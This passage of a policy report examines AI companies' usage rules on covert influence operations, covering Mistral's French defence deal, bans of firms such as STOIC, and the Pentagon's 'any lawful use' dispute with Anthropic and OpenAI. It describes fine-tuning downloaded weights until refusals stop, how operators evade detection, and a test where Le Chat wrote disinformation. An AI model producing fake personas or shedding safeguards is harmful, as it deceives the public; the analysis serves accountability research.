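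The framework agreement is not public and may contain its own restrictions. Mistral's standard terms for customers who host its products, Mistral AI (2026), give some idea of what these might be. Mistral may audit such a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, and may demand the destruction of unauthorised copies. It applies the usage policy only to its tools that generate audio, and explicitly forbids customers to use them for disinformation or to clone voices without consent. Under these terms, a customer could not use the audio tools to fake a foreign minister's voice, but the usage policy would not stop it from using Mistral's other products to write posts in the names of invented voters.

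Little is known about what the French forces use Mistral's models for. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) mentions robotics, embedded systems and multimodal models. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, supervises the agreement. The ministry told NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that its staff would use a customised version of Le Chat Enterprise with no internet access.

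*Convaincre pour vaincre* (Bansept 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, is the best evidence of interest in influence work. Laurent Bansept is an army colonel who in 2026 took command of the CIAE, the French forces' joint centre for influence and psychological operations. He treats the partnership with Mistral as a first step towards technological sovereignty in this field, because it ensures that the capacity for "analysis and production" relies on models and infrastructure that France controls. Production here means making content, so he is considering more than detection. But the study states his personal opinion and does not show that his centre uses Mistral. He writes that the centre's digital operations group uses AI tools to detect and characterise hostile campaigns, but he does not name the supplier.

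France's public 2021 doctrine on online influence, as Bansept describes it, allows French forces to send messages that mislead an adversary into revealing his plans or positions. France also maintains a "refus du mensonge", a refusal to lie, and promises to respect the law of war. These principles are compatible if France owes the truth to the public but not to enemy commanders. Truthful surrender messages would be uncontroversial under this doctrine.

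Invented civilians are a harder case. Bansept argues that a more offensive communication strategy would require means of production and distribution that are "démarquées", which probably means not visibly connected to the French state. He is stricter about operations within France, where constitutional rules allow the armed forces to act only in support of the civil authorities. He wants them to protect French society from manipulation, not to influence it ("non à influencer"), which excludes task 5.

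Mistral's written rule against deception is also a poor guide to what its models refuse. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of the free public version in April 2026. The testers asked the chatbot to turn each of ten false claims about the war in Iran into something shareable, such as a news story or a caption. It complied with eight of the ten requests in English and nine in French. In one case it wrote a convincing report that Iran had shot down an American fighter jet, when Kuwait had done so by mistake. Ten claims are a small sample, and the ministry uses a different version. But the testers used Mistral's own platform as ordinary users, and the usage policy does apply there.

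### When the customer holds the weights

A company that hosts its model can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close the account. OpenAI caught the Russian operators of the "Burke Institute" because their prompts passed through its systems. But when a customer has the model's weights and runs it on its own machines, the company doesn't receive the prompts.

A psychological operations unit could use its own copy of Llama 4 to write posts for the forty invented residents. If the model refused, the unit could train it further on examples of the posts it wants until the refusals stopped. Meta forbids users to remove safety measures intentionally, so this retraining would probably break the licence, as would the posts. But Meta could not detect either violation through the model itself. It asks people to report unlicensed uses by email, so an outsider would have to recognise that a post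 in a foreign language came from Llama and that an army was behind it.

The company could still withdraw the licence. xAI's licence for Grok 2, an older model with downloadable weights, is "revocable" and ties commercial use to the company's acceptable use policy. Further use after revocation would be a breach, but the customer's copy of the model would keep working. To win a lawsuit, the company would need evidence of what happened inside a government network, possibly a classified one.

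The same problem affects models that a company supplies privately for a customer to host, as Mistral does for France. Mistral's annual audit is stronger on paper than anything Meta has for Llama, but the French forces seem very unlikely to open a secret influence operation to a supplier's auditors. In its 2024 terms, Mistral told customers who used its models through a cloud provider that it had "zero access" to their infrastructure.

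Mistral's documents are also inconsistent about whether any rule applies to its downloadable models. The model card for Mistral Medium 3.5, a technical description published with the model, "strictly prohibits" generating disinformation. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories* interprets this ban as applying to downloaded copies through the usage policy. But the usage policy excludes open-source models, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that model cards are not legally binding, so the ban is more a request than a rule unless the model's licence repeats it.

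A company that hosts its model can choose to look at what customers do with it, which it cannot do once it has handed over the weights, but hosting does not guarantee enforcement either. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models examined ten leading developers in 2023, all of which published their rules on use. Its *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three disclosed how they enforced them. That count is out of date, because the companies have published more since then, including the threat reports.

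Governments have good reasons to want this independence. Bansept worries that France conducts much of its online influence through foreign platforms, and asks what would happen if the owner of X suspended a campaign or buried official posts. A model hosted in the United States would create a similar dependence and would also reveal French military plans to a foreign company. On this view, an elected government should decide how its army communicates, and a supplier's veto has no democratic basis. But with this independence, nobody outside the government can check whether it follows its own rules. Social media companies can still catch some of the results, since fake residents need accounts, but Meta could remove a network of these accounts from Facebook without learning that Llama had written their posts.

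### The six companies' policies

The table compares the public policies as they apply to an ordinary customer, excluding unpublished contracts. The tasks are (1) analysing foreign propaganda, (2) drafting a signed broadcast abroad, (3) writing true surrender messages, (4) running invented personas abroad and (5) secretly swaying a government's own voters. "Unclear" means that the policy can be read in more than one way.

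| Company | Names influence operations? | Bans hidden or false sources? | Exempts governments in writing? | Tasks forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | False: yes, as "deceit". Hidden: unclear | No standing exemption; case-by-case exceptions | 4 and 5; 3 without approval if the purpose is military |
| Anthropic | Not by that term, but has a section on deceptive campaigns | Both | Not automatically; contracts may change the rules for certain governments | 4 and 5; tracking individuals in 1; 3 unclear if unsigned |
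| Google | No | False: probably. Hidden: unclear | No; a general exception for public benefit could apply | 4 and 5, probably; tracking individuals without consent in 1 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No, but names disinformation and fake engagement | False: yes. Hidden: unclear | Not in the policy; announcements open Llama to selected governments | 4 and 5; 3 under the military ban; 1 unclear for intelligence agencies |
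| xAI | No | False: yes. Hidden: unclear since August 2026 | No | 4 and 5; 1 unclear for intelligence agencies; 2 and 3 unclear if AI use is undisclosed |
| Mistral, own platform | No, but has a rule on misinformation | False: yes. Hidden: unclear | No | 4 and 5; 3 under the military ban in the 2025 text; 1 and 2 unclear for armed forces |
| Mistral, customer-hosted or open models | Policy does not apply | Policy does not apply, except to audio tools under the standard hosting terms | No exemption needed | None under the usage policy, except for audio; the contract or licence may differ |

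## The STOIC campaign from Israel and other bans on public accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts that they find running covert influence operations, and publish some of the cases. Most of the operations they have described came from China, Russia or Iran. The case closest to a democratic government involves STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm whose accounts OpenAI banned in May 2024. A week after OpenAI announced the ban, The New York Times reported that an Israeli ministry had paid for the firm's campaign. The ministry denied this.

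### From detection to a ban

Anthropic's automated systems look for signs that someone is building an operation, such as requests to plan a campaign, choose its targets and write its material. A social network usually sees the posts only once they are circulating, so the AI company may detect the operation earlier. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), seven of the nine influence cases began with the company's own detection or investigations. The other two began with tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, and one from OpenAI, which had noticed suspicious activity by a returning operator on its own platform.

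Investigators then search for the generated text online, because an exact match links an account to a live post. OpenAI uses its own models for some of this work, which has cut certain steps from hours or days to a few minutes, according to its report *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024).

Attribution often depends on what the operators type. Some Iranian operators used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location, but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. The operators of a network probably from China asked ChatGPT to write a performance review that detailed how they had set up the network. One of them claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this. Investigators can often establish a country of origin and sometimes an employer, but the paying client is harder to identify.

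After a ban, the company shares web domains, account names and similar clues with other companies, and adds the operators' habits to its automated detection. The operators may still come back. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A refusal may not stop a campaign either. ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but OpenAI found that his later status reports suggested his colleagues had run it without ChatGPT.

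Neither company can see what happens to a text once it leaves the platform, so they estimate its reach from public posts and other companies' data. Both use the Breakout Scale, a scale from 1 to 6 published by the Brookings Institution. An operation in Category 2 has posted on several platforms, but there is no sign that real people outside the network spread its content.

### What STOIC did with ChatGPT

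According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), STOIC used ChatGPT to write web articles and social media comments, and to invent people with biographies that matched a chosen age, gender and location. It posted the comments on Instagram, Facebook and X, and put other material on four websites made to look like they belonged to activist groups. Its fake accounts also replied to its own posts, so a reader could see a whole conversation that STOIC had written.

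In the only refusal OpenAI mentions in this case, the model would not give STOIC personal information about Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation. OpenAI does not mention any refusal to invent personas, which is the part of STOIC's work that most resembles task 4.

The firm ran several campaigns at once:

- In the United States, it accused pro-Palestinian student protesters of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, and described Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life.
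- In Canada, it warned about "radical Islamists".
- In Israel, it praised the Histadrut and its leaders in Hebrew.
- In India, it criticised the ruling party, the BJP, and praised the opposition Congress party during the 2024 elections. OpenAI disrupted some of this activity less than 24 hours after it began.

STOIC also appeared to be preparing a campaign for Ghana. It sometimes moved accounts from one subject to another, so an account posing as a Canadian might start posting about Indian politics.

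Much of the work was careless. Several accounts used the same profile picture, and sometimes two of them replied to the same post. One account answered a post about Donald Trump's taste in music with a complaint that Qatar was "buying up" America. The campaign's YouTube channel for Canada had a single video with no views. OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 and found little or no engagement except from STOIC's own accounts. It noted that Meta and X had already disabled many accounts, which may have lowered the engagement figures.

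Meta investigated separately, after the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published research on suspicious accounts on X. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Facebook pages and one group. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens. Meta's automated systems had caught many of them before the investigation began, and STOIC kept replacing them, probably with accounts bought from dealers. STOIC also appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Real users often replied to its comments by calling them propaganda. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

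Meta counted about 500 followers for the pages and about 2,000 for the Instagram accounts. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, counted more than 40,000 across X, Facebook and Instagram. The difference may come largely from X, which Meta's figures exclude, and many of the followers may have been bots. Neither figure suggests that the campaign changed many minds, but follower counts cannot show whether a congressional office mistook the comments for constituents' views.

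### The ministry and the missing client

The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which handles relations with Jews abroad, commissioned the campaign aimed at Americans in October 2023, soon after the war in Gaza began. The ministry allocated about $2 million and hired STOIC. The fake accounts focused on members of Congress, especially Black Democrats such as Hakeem Jeffries and Raphael Warnock, and urged them to keep funding Israel's military. ChatGPT wrote many of the posts. Some of the campaign's accounts were still active on X in June 2024, after OpenAI and Meta had acted against it.

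The newspaper relied on four unnamed current and former members of the ministry and on documents that included a message about the budget. The ministry denied any involvement or connection to STOIC and called the claims "baseless", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers*. OPB's *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (2024) reports that the minister, Amichai Chikli, also denied them. STOIC did not respond to the newspaper. Four insiders and supporting documents are stronger evidence than a general denial, so the ministry probably paid, but no court or public inquiry is known to have tested the claim.

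OpenAI attributed the operation only to STOIC. It called the firm a "for-hire" actor, which implies a client, but did not say who the client was or whether it had looked for one. In its summary of the case, OpenAI wrote that "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". It later republished the case under the subtitle "Israel-linked influence activity", which could refer to the firm's location or to the state, and again named no client. Franklin and colleagues also named only the firm.

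OpenAI may not have known about the ministry's contract with STOIC, because it would appear in ChatGPT conversations only if an employee mentioned it, whereas the reporters had sources inside the ministry. STOIC probably had other clients, because a ministry for Jews abroad has no obvious reason to praise a trade union or attack India's ruling party. The newspaper's account covers only the American campaign, and the clients for the others remain unknown.

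If the newspaper is right, the campaign closely resembled the Pentagon's in the Philippines, because in both a democracy paid for fake citizens to influence the public of a friendly country. OpenAI banned the accounts, so it applied its rule against invented personas to a firm working for a democratic government. But STOIC was an ordinary customer with no known exception to the usage policy, so the ban doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the ministry had asked for approval first.

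### Marketing firms and election campaigns

In June 2025 OpenAI described a similar firm, Comm&Sense, which worked on domestic politics in the Philippines. The firm gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events, asked it to suggest themes for replies, then had it write large batches of comments, usually ten words or fewer, on each theme. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, sometimes nicknaming her "Princess Fiona". Comm&Sense also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the operation, in which it said it had created five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda.

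The firm posted at least thousands of comments, but none that OpenAI found received more than nine replies, likes or shares. On Facebook, it tried to flood the comment sections. It generated several hundred comments for one news report, but the post had about 23,000 in all. The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and one video passed a million views, though some of that engagement was probably fake. After the ban, the operators apparently tried several times to return.

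OpenAI refers to the firm's "presumed current client" but does not name the client. If the president's office paid, this was task 5, a government secretly swaying its own voters. A campaign paid for by a party or a wealthy supporter would also be hidden, but it would not be a government's, and the comments would look the same.

Anthropic's first threat report, published in March 2025, described a network that sold influence "as a service" to clients. By September 2026, Anthropic treated such sales as a trend and noted that they give clients plausible deniability. Its largest new example was LKM Company, an advertising agency in France that ran about 70 fake news websites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for readers in the United States, Brazil, France, the Democratic Republic of Congo and elsewhere. It gave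 the same story opposite political slants for different audiences.

The 318 articles about Congo on LKM's sites mostly supported the Congolese government in its dispute with Rwanda. Anthropic thought that one or more customers with an interest in the conflict might have paid for them, but it could not confirm the customers' identities and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

A second vendor, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri of Istanbul, used Claude to build a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The system covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies, drew on millions of voter records and controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The operators presented it as a tool against disinformation. Someone requested one million artificial views for an account belonging to the sitting prime minister, but this does not show that he or his office knew about it. The operators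 also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

In Kenya, a single operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic considered the work plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement. The same operator advertised retail brands the same way, so the political tweets may also have been a marketing job.

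These cases suggest government involvement but don't establish it. In each case it was clear who benefited, but a politician can benefit from a campaign that someone else ordered.

### Operations from China, Russia and Iran

Many of the companies' other cases involve foreign operators trying to influence democracies. OpenAI learned from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more clusters of accounts that probably came from China. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, using Claude to spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

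In October 2026 OpenAI reported on two operations that hid who was running them. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. Operators in Iran invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers.

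These two operations may have reached more people than STOIC did, because they used the existing audiences of real publications or hired real researchers. Anthropic also found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their material. For example, a local radio station broadcast content daily from a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic placed in Category 4.

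### The count by country

The table breaks down 29 influence operations in the two companies' reports by origin. OpenAI's two Chinese clusters of June 2026 count as separate operations, and Anthropic's three related Iranian accounts count as one.

| Reports | China | Russia | Iran | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
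| OpenAI, February to October 2026 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **8** | **9** | **4** | **8** |

China, Russia and Iran account for 21 of the 29 operations. The companies attributed none to a democratic government, though STOIC's would count as one if the newspaper's account is correct. Six of the other seven in the last column were run by Comm&Sense, LKM, BBS, the Kenyan operator, a supporter of an opposition party in Bangladesh, and a network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group. Anthropic traced the seventh with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

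This sample of the published cases omits OpenAI's reports of October 2024 and February 2025 and Anthropic's reports of 2025. It also omits two operations from February 2026, "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell", because OpenAI's summary does not give their origins. Some operations had appeared in earlier reports. For example, OpenAI (2025) again caught "Stop News", a probably Russian campaign that it first described in 2024.

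The comparison also mixes two standards, where an operation came from and whether there is proof that a government ordered it. Many of the 21 operations are on the list because their operators seemed to be in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI did not always identify a state sponsor. For example, it could not name the people or organisations behind the Iranian journalists. Judged by origin, the list also includes at least three operations from democracies (Israel, the Philippines and France), and a fourth if Kenya counts as one. If only operations with proof of government orders count, the total for China, Russia and Iran falls well below 21. Some would remain, because Anthropic tied its Iranian case to named state institutions and described the Central African one as directed by the Russian state.

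### Why no case leads to a democratic government

One possible explanation is that democracies run fewer of these operations. They do run some, as the Pentagon's campaign against the Chinese vaccine showed. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council told GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that a government already running such operations would "of course" use AI to work faster and more cheaply. The Chinese effort that OpenAI described, with its thousands of accounts, is larger than any American one on the public record. But that record includes only operations that someone has caught, so the difference may partly reflect who gets caught.

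Democratic governments also have other ways to get the technology. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so operators there who want ChatGPT or Claude have to evade the restrictions and use public accounts, which the companies' investigators monitor. An American military unit can use a model under a government contract, where outsiders know little about the monitoring, or download one and run it privately. This difference in access probably explains much of the pattern, without any bad faith by the companies. It also fits the fact that the democratic actors they do catch are mostly marketing firms without government contracts. But it is not a complete explanation, because Chinese operators also have alternatives. The Chinese law enforcement operation used locally installed models, especially Chinese ones, yet one of its members still turned to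 ChatGPT.

Detection may work less well on operators in democracies. The operators of one probably Chinese network in OpenAI's reports left clues to their location by writing prompts in Chinese and working mostly during mainland business hours. An American contractor who writes in English from Virginia looks like millions of other customers. Investigators also build on years of outside research into known Russian and Chinese networks, and a new contractor has no such history. The companies did find firms in Israel, France and the Philippines, but they had difficulty tracing those firms to their clients. Hiring a contractor can therefore help a government hide its role.

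The companies might also be reluctant to name customers and allies. They choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its published cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI wrote that its mission requires it to disrupt covert interference in democracies by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". That passage does not mention democratic governments, although OpenAI's definition of a covert influence operation applies to any government. Both companies have sold to the US government, so they have a commercial motive for silence. Critics consider the result a double standard.

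Technology companies are sometimes willing to embarrass people close to a friendly government. OpenAI named an Israeli firm during a war in which the United States was arming Israel, and Anthropic accused officials of the UAE, an important American partner. Meta went further in the report that covered STOIC, where Franklin and colleagues linked a network of fake accounts to the youth organisation of Croatia's governing party. However, none of these examples involved an American agency, and an AI company risks much more by exposing a large customer than by exposing a small marketing firm.

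The published cases don't show which explanation matters most. There would be no published case whether an American unit had never used ChatGPT for personas, had done so under a contract, had escaped detection on a public account, or had been caught and warned privately. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University similarly warned against reading too much into OpenAI's first report, because nobody knew which operations remained undiscovered.

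If the companies published the number of bans for influence operations by country, including cases they chose not to describe, outsiders could check whether the choice of cases to describe had distorted the pattern. The figures would still leave out undetected operators and might leave out government contracts.

When someone else exposes a democratic government's campaign that used AI, outsiders can also check whether the company whose model wrote the posts had already reported it. STOIC is the only case here that allows this check, and OpenAI did reasonably well, because it named the firm before the newspaper identified the ministry. But the Atlantic Council's researchers had exposed parts of the network months earlier, so the case provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would have found it alone.

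## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

OpenAI could ban STOIC under its public rules because STOIC was an ordinary customer. The US armed forces buy AI under contracts, and since September 2025 the Pentagon has pressed its suppliers to allow any lawful use in those contracts. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded it. OpenAI accepted a clause allowing use for "all lawful purposes" and published three red lines of its own. None of these limits mentions influence operations.

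### The prototype agreements of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to redacted contracts The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. That wording could cover almost anything an army does, including influence work. The Intercept lists the applications as warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. The Pentagon later added items to what it was buying, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

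The companies do much more than sell software to the Pentagon. The Pentagon may brief them on its missions and on threats, while they advise on its AI strategy and take part in exercises with its staff. A company might therefore learn that a command was planning an influence campaign, but it probably could not tell the public.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law at George Washington University, describes Anthropic's agreement as an "other transaction", a type of agreement outside the government's main rulebook for contracts. That rulebook supplies standard clauses and a standard way to settle disputes. Without it, the restrictions on a model are whatever the two sides negotiate.

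Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks by a separate route, inside software from the contractor Palantir. Tillipman points out that such a deployment may depend on a private agreement between the contractor and the AI company, with different rights and restrictions. So a limit in Anthropic's own contract with the Pentagon would not necessarily apply to every soldier who used Claude.

### The January memorandum and Anthropic's refusal

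In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked the company to remove its usage policy and permit "all lawful uses", according to the complaint Anthropic filed the following March. Later in 2025, the Pentagon extended the demand to every current and future deployment of Claude.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in early January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Tillipman quotes a second instruction, to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The public argument was mostly about surveillance and weapons, but this instruction covers any usage restriction that may limit lawful military work. That includes OpenAI's ban on deceit and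 Anthropic's ban on fake personas, because a persona campaign abroad can be lawful with the right approvals.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the demand. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or force it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

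Amodei refused the demand on 26 February and published his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government needs no warrant to buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and a model can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, though he thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence.

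On 27 February, after President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. But he also required Anthropic to keep serving the armed forces for up to six months. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here", according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed with the federal appeals court in Washington. The formal notice of the designation arrived later that day.

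### Agreements with other companies

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that the deal was "rushed". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March, Altman announced extra clauses on surveillance, which Tillipman attributes to this backlash and not to any formal legal review.

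Along with those clauses, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This does little to limit psychological operations, because other parts of the military run most of them. In a contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, OpenAI agreed to place engineers with military users, including "combatant commands", which include SOCOM and the regional headquarters. Excluding the intelligence agencies mainly affects task 1, the analysis of foreign propaganda, which is the least controversial of the five sample tasks.

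The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. Two other documents contained the request for minimal refusals, but the Pentagon and OpenAI told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

The Pentagon soon made follow-up agreements with Google and xAI for its classified networks, and agreements with other firms came on 1 May. Less is known about these agreements. When The Intercept published its report in September 2026, it was still waiting for the Google and xAI contracts that correspond to OpenAI's. The documents it had for those two companies contained no oversight section.

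### The procurement clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar rule for its own contracts in March 2026. The draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A company's ban on fake personas might then have had no effect on a civilian agency with legal authority to use them, though few agencies have that authority.

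GSA dropped both provisions in June after industry criticism, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and only features the supplier already sold commercially. An agency that bought a model to translate documents, for example, could no longer claim a right to use it for any lawful purpose.

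The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which contracting officers can apply before the formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA still has to complete that rulemaking, which will include another public comment period.

Neither Will nor the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), reports that GSA restored the lawful-purpose licence. Wiley notes that the clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. But a ban on personas conflicts with the clause only if the clause gives an agency a right to create them, and the June version did not. Unless GSA added that right to the final text, the companies' rules on deception probably still apply in civilian contracts that include them.

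The final clause also requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately. This protects the official who asks the question, but it doesn't require the agency to be truthful in what it publishes.

### The two designations in court

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and a different court reviews each designation.

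One designation relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which applies only to the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in a federal court in California, and Judge Rita Lin struck it down on 27 August 2026. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios expected the government to appeal.

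The second designation rests on section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review it. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the statute (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the second designation stands, whatever happens to the first.

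Neither court had to decide whether a supplier may forbid influence operations, but the Washington ruling makes it riskier to insist on any restriction that the Pentagon dislikes. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic has an interest in making the ruling sound extreme. Still, a company considering a ban on persona campaigns would have to consider that it might be excluded.

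### Whether either company held out for a limit on influence operations

Anthropic almost certainly did not make such a limit a condition of a new contract. In its complaint, Anthropic says it "substantially agreed" to all lawful uses except for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In its appeal brief, it says it was willing to modify its restrictions as long as it kept those two. Amodei said the same publicly during the talks, before Anthropic sued.

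Amodei wrote that in "a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values. Using fake citizens to join another democracy's debates would have been an obvious case to add. His argument that surveillance law is outdated also applies fairly well to influence operations, because Congress wrote section 1631 in 2019, before language models could run a convincing persona. However, his surveillance limit protects Americans, while a ban on foreign personas would mainly protect people abroad. His argument about unreliable weapons does not apply, because Claude can easily write posts for invented people.

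The evidence about OpenAI is less direct, because the company has described its negotiations in less detail. It published its three red lines while defending the deal against critics, and claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use. A ban on propaganda would have strengthened that defence, so its absence from the list is probably significant. In September a spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the same three restrictions.

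It is therefore sound to infer that neither company refused to sign without a limit on influence operations, but their contracts may still contain one. Anthropic's earlier terms probably did. Anthropic says in its brief that its usage policy and government addendum prohibited autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance "among other things", and that the Pentagon accepted its limits for more than a year. The other prohibitions may well have included disinformation campaigns, since the exceptions Anthropic described in 2024 kept that ban in place. If so, the Pentagon used Claude under a restriction on influence work without objecting to it.

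Anthropic's offer to give up its other restrictions never became a contract, and the word "substantially" allows for small exceptions that the company had no reason to mention in court. Anthropic also says that it has never offered a customer a model without a usage policy. That is difficult to reconcile with its agreement to remove the policy for the Pentagon, unless it meant to replace the policy with a very short one. A short policy could have kept a rule on disinformation, but Anthropic says that only the two well-known restrictions were conditions of the deal.

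The unpublished part of OpenAI's contract could limit influence operations, but this is unlikely. Hegseth had just ordered the removal of restrictions on lawful uses, and a ban on fake personas abroad would have taken away an option that the law allows. The limits that OpenAI published are mostly tied to existing law and Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon could accept them without giving up anything it considered lawful. If the contract does contain a limit on influence operations, the Pentagon might prefer to keep it secret so that adversaries don't learn what American units cannot do with the model.

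OpenAI's usage policy, which bans deceit, might also limit the Pentagon if their agreement makes it part of the contract. The outcome would then depend on whether the policy or the rest of the contract prevails when they conflict. The clause permits lawful purposes only when they are consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the usage policy is such a protocol. The Pentagon would probably answer that the phrase means the government's own procedures. The Pentagon's reading fits better, because the published clauses otherwise refer to statutes, the Constitution and Pentagon directives. OpenAI's current policy also preserves express permissions in existing contracts, and "all lawful purposes" looks like one.

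### Indirect limits in the surveillance clauses

OpenAI's surveillance clauses do not mention influence work, but they restrict some of it. They bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. SOCOM wants to profile its critics, and a unit that used OpenAI's models to track an American reporter for this purpose would probably break the contract.

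Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may nevertheless "swallow the prohibition", because the published text does not define domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could argue that the clause does not cover information about Americans that a system collects by accident during a broader task. For example, a program that profiled everyone who disagreed with a campaign in Manila might build a file on an American critic before anyone noticed the person's nationality.

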